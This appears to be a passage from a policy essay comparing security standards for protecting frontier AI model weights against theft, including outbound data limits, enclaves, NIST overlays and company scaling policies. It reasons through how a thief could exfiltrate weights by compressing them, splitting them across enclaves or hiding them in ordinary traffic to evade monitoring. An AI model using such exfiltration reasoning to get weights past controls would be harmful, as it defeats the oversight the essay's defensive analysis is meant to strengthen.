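A limit on outgoing data can't do much to protect the weights of a popular chatbot, even if the company accepts some inconvenience, because a public service has to send out so much data. Serving 100,000 customers at once, at 50 tokens a second each, would require 83 Mbit/s. At that rate, a 1 TB file could leave in about 27 hours.

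The draft is written for the difficult case, in which AI agents do the research. If 10,000 agents each produced 50 tokens a second, they would need about 66 times the capacity the limit allows, so most of those tokens would have to stay inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, and sending out only a high-level plan that a less capable model outside the enclave turns into code. If only one token in 100 had to leave, the agents would stay comfortably within the limit.

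Compressed weights take less time to steal. Rounding each weight from eight bits to four halves the file size, which halves the times in the table. To get back to two years, the company would have to lower the limit to about 63 kbit/s, or 3,800 tokens a second. The ban on unsigned code should make it hard for a thief to compress the weights inside the enclave. But companies often compress models themselves to cut running costs, in which case the smaller file is already there. The limit should therefore be based on the smallest version that a thief would want.

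If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own limit of 127 kbit/s, a thief who can use all ten could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 73 days. A company with several enclaves should therefore divide one total limit among them.

However, the theft would take two years only if the thief had the whole connection. Staff would notice if their answers stopped arriving, so a careful thief would have to hide the weights in ordinary traffic. A thief using 5% of the capacity would need 40 years to copy the full file, or 20 for the compressed one. The draft also calls for monitoring, but the main advantage of the limit is that it still holds if the monitoring fails.

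A limit on the outbound data rate doesn't protect small secrets. Even with the limit, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in two thousandths of a second, and a 10 GB adapter, the file that stores a fine-tuned model's changes, in about a week. The limit also doesn't apply to drives that carry weights between enclaves. Protecting those drives requires good encryption, keys that travel separately and people the company trusts, and the classified rules handle all three well.

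### NIST's unfinished overlays

Since 2025, NIST has been working on a version of SP 800-53 for AI, originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. In October 2026 NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project is much less ambitious than its new name suggests, and covers five uses of AI, including ordinary language-model assistants.

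The most detailed text so far is an outline on predictive AI that NIST (2026) released in January. Its two examples are software that predicts when machines will need maintenance and software that screens job applicants. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by about mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In late October the project's page still had only the outline. A separate volume, which will cover AI developers, is the most likely to matter for frontier weights.

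The outline assumes that an AI system is "moderate impact", the middle of three federal categories. That may be reasonable for a hiring tool, but a model whose theft could help someone make a weapon belongs in the highest category. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

Both NIST and the SL5 Standard use the control on preventing exfiltration, but the SL5 Standard uses it to stop someone from copying the weight file. The NIST outline focuses more on attackers who learn about a model or its training data by using the model, and suggests tests for this kind of extraction. A company that offers its model to the public needs protection from both threats, so the two documents could complement each other.

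NIST also applies the principle of least privilege to machines. Training systems, the services that run models and the agents that monitor them would each get their own identity, with access only to the data and models they need. This is a useful addition to the classified rules, whose need-to-know principle is mainly about people. But the outline is guidance for organisations to adapt and does not describe a defence against a foreign intelligence service, so it is not yet an alternative to the classified rules.

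### What companies promise

Companies have also written security levels into their own safety policies. AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of AI companies' safety plans, compared three of them before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026:

- Google DeepMind recommended levels from roughly SL2 to SL4 on RAND's scale. SL4 was for models that could do AI research with hardly any human involvement.
- OpenAI had a "High" standard and planned to define a stricter "Critical" one later. The High standard didn't specify which attackers it was meant to stop, and AI Lab Watch thought it sounded like SL2 or slightly better.
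- Anthropic had a standard, ASL-3, against most non-state attackers, and promised a later one that would protect against states.

Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required the company to check whether its weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers", and Anthropic published the full test with the policy. The same version widened an exception for insiders. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but according to Anthropic's summary, the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic made the change because it was about to need the standard and couldn't meet the old wording.

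In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to protect against states on its own. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

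The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only as a recommendation for the industry. The recommendation covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and models that could automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research and to keep central records of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of theft or sabotage. The company had launched the research projects by April.

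*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic withdrew only a promise about the future and did not lower any protection already in place. Withdrawing the promise was more honest than keeping one the company didn't expect to fulfil, but it leaves Anthropic with no unilateral commitment to stop a state from stealing its weights.

Even the industry-wide recommendation may be too weak. Anthropic wants companies with models that can automate AI research to show that theft wouldn't help even the best-funded states cause a catastrophe. But on RAND's scale, SL4 stops most standard operations by leading states, and only SL5 is meant to stop their highest-priority ones. A state would surely make stealing an automated AI researcher a high priority. The SL5 Standard applies SL5 to almost the same situation.

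The lower level, SL4, might be enough if China and the United States both joined a credible international safety agreement. Anthropic would base the requirement on the strongest attackers outside such an agreement, so countries inside it wouldn't have to count as threats to each other's weights. No such agreement exists, and a company that builds for SL4 would find it hard to upgrade its buildings and chips quickly if the agreement never came.

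These policies are useful because, unlike the classified rules, they tie security to what a model can do. But they are much weaker than those rules as protection against states.

### The EU code and an Illinois law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic counts the code, along with laws in California and New York, among the first government efforts to make companies publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

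Under the code, each company states which attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It must also include others, such as foreign intelligence services, if the company should expect them given what its models can do. This leaves the company considerable discretion but, unlike a list of certified products, gives inspectors a stated goal to test against.

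The code's specific measures for weights are sensible and fairly modest. Companies keep a register of every device and location that stores weights, encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys in a secure chip, and use confidential computing where appropriate. AES-256 from CNSA 2.0 satisfies the encryption requirement, so the code sets about the same minimum for stored weights as the US rules for classified data, without making companies wait for an American certificate.

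Illinois has gone further by making protection compulsory. From January 1, 2027, a state law will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Companies will need some way to show that their safeguards are good enough, and may well turn to one of these standards.

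In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE released a narrower open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) states that the standard's public demonstration used made-up evidence in place of reports from real chips. The demonstration shows how the parts are meant to fit together, but it can't show whether a stolen hardware key would defeat them.

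### Cost and lost speed

Many people in the industry would object that SL5 is too burdensome. The buildings and shielded racks are expensive, but slower research is probably the bigger burden. AI Lab Watch thinks companies need SL5 before AI greatly speeds up AI research, but agrees that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive.

In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force says it wants American AI companies to prepare now so that they can switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The companies would pay for long-term preparations in advance but keep working as they do now until a model was worth the extra protection. The draft standard uses the six-month figure.

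This plan is good for buildings and chips. It is less convincing for the decision to switch, because the company would have to slow its research just when its models had become most useful for research and its competitors were moving fastest. Six months is also a long time to keep a valuable model on weaker systems. A rule that applied to every company and named the capability that triggers the switch would be more reliable than leaving the decision to each chief executive.

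Companies will sometimes accept a delay. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safety and security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is about 12% of a year, close to the 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner used as an illustration, but this is a single pause, while SL5 would slow the work every day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines the company's voluntary steps with proposed principles for legislation, which fits the view that one company can't sustain such slowdowns alone for long.

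### Training across several sites

The ban on direct links between enclaves is a serious problem for a company that trains one model in several data centres. In ordinary training, the machines exchange updates every few seconds. One full exchange for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 2 TB, which would take four years at 127 kbit/s.

Drives can carry enough data. A van that delivers 1,000 TB a day averages about 93 Gbit/s, nearly as much as a 100 Gbit/s link. But the sites would have to wait a day between deliveries. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site would do 8,640 steps before receiving updates from the others, and by then their versions of the model might have diverged too much to combine well. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets groups of machines work separately for about 500 steps. That requires far fewer exchanges than updating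 at every step, but still about 17 a day.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, daily exchanges during reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Making the attempts takes a lot of computing, and day-old weights may work tolerably for it. They also ask whether using several encryptors in a row might make long-distance links safe, in which case the ban could be relaxed.

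Until someone answers that question, the safest choice is to do the most sensitive training at one site. This will be easy for some companies and very expensive for others, depending mostly on where they can get electricity. The classified rules allow encrypted links between sites, which makes them more practical than the SL5 Standard on this point. They are also riskier, because a link that can transfer a model in 80 seconds can leak it just as quickly.

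### Untested controls and missing chips

Nobody has yet shown that a frontier company can work under the SL5 Standard, or that the standard would keep state attackers out. The classified rules, by contrast, have been used for decades, though most of their record is secret. Contributors to the SL5 draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, so its designers understand both frontier companies and government security. But contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and their advice is no substitute for evidence from a site operating under the standard.

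Some of the new controls are much easier to test than others. To check the limit on outgoing data, an engineer can try to send more than it allows and measure what arrives. Making sure that data has no other way out is harder, and the underlying NIST control already calls for regular exfiltration tests. The draft also requires screening data for hidden attacks, although it states that no adequate method exists. A company should rely on the outgoing data limit and treat screening as research.

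The chips are a separate difficulty because current ones don't meet the draft's requirements. The draft calls for accelerators that protect their own memory without help from the server, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that suitable chips will be available in time. If the missing features take three years to develop, a company that asked for them at the end of 2026 would get them at the end of 2029, when the draft's target period ends.

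The most useful parts don't need new chips. A company could put today's accelerators in an enclave, require signed code and limit outgoing data at the enclave's edge. An attacker who compromised the server could then read the weights but would still have trouble sending them out. This would fall short of SL5, because a technician with physical access might still get at the data, but it would be a big improvement on leaving the weights on machines with fast connections to other systems.

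### Dependence on the government

The last objection is that a private company may not be able to achieve SL5 on its own. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies may need government help to vet staff well enough. Companies would also need official cooperation to get Type 1 encryptors and to use the Trusted Foundry programme, which provides access to vetted chip makers and is normally open only to the government and its contractors. The task force hopes for research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Feldman and colleagues would make the government responsible for protecting the companies.

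All this is true, but the classified rules depend on the government even more. A company can't grant a clearance or accredit a real SCIF, but it can build an enclave, sign its code and limit its outgoing data without anyone's permission. The SL5 Standard includes these measures, and they are useful even if government help never comes.

If the government does help, the company can combine the two sets of rules. The government could vet the people who handle the weights and accredit the buildings, while the company kept the enclaves and data limits that the SL5 Standard describes. This would probably be better than either set alone. The sixth premise is therefore right about vetting and accreditation, where the private substitutes are weaker, but wrong about the machines that hold decrypted weights. Neither set of rules is sufficient for a model that has to serve the public, because both rely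 on isolation that a public service can't have.
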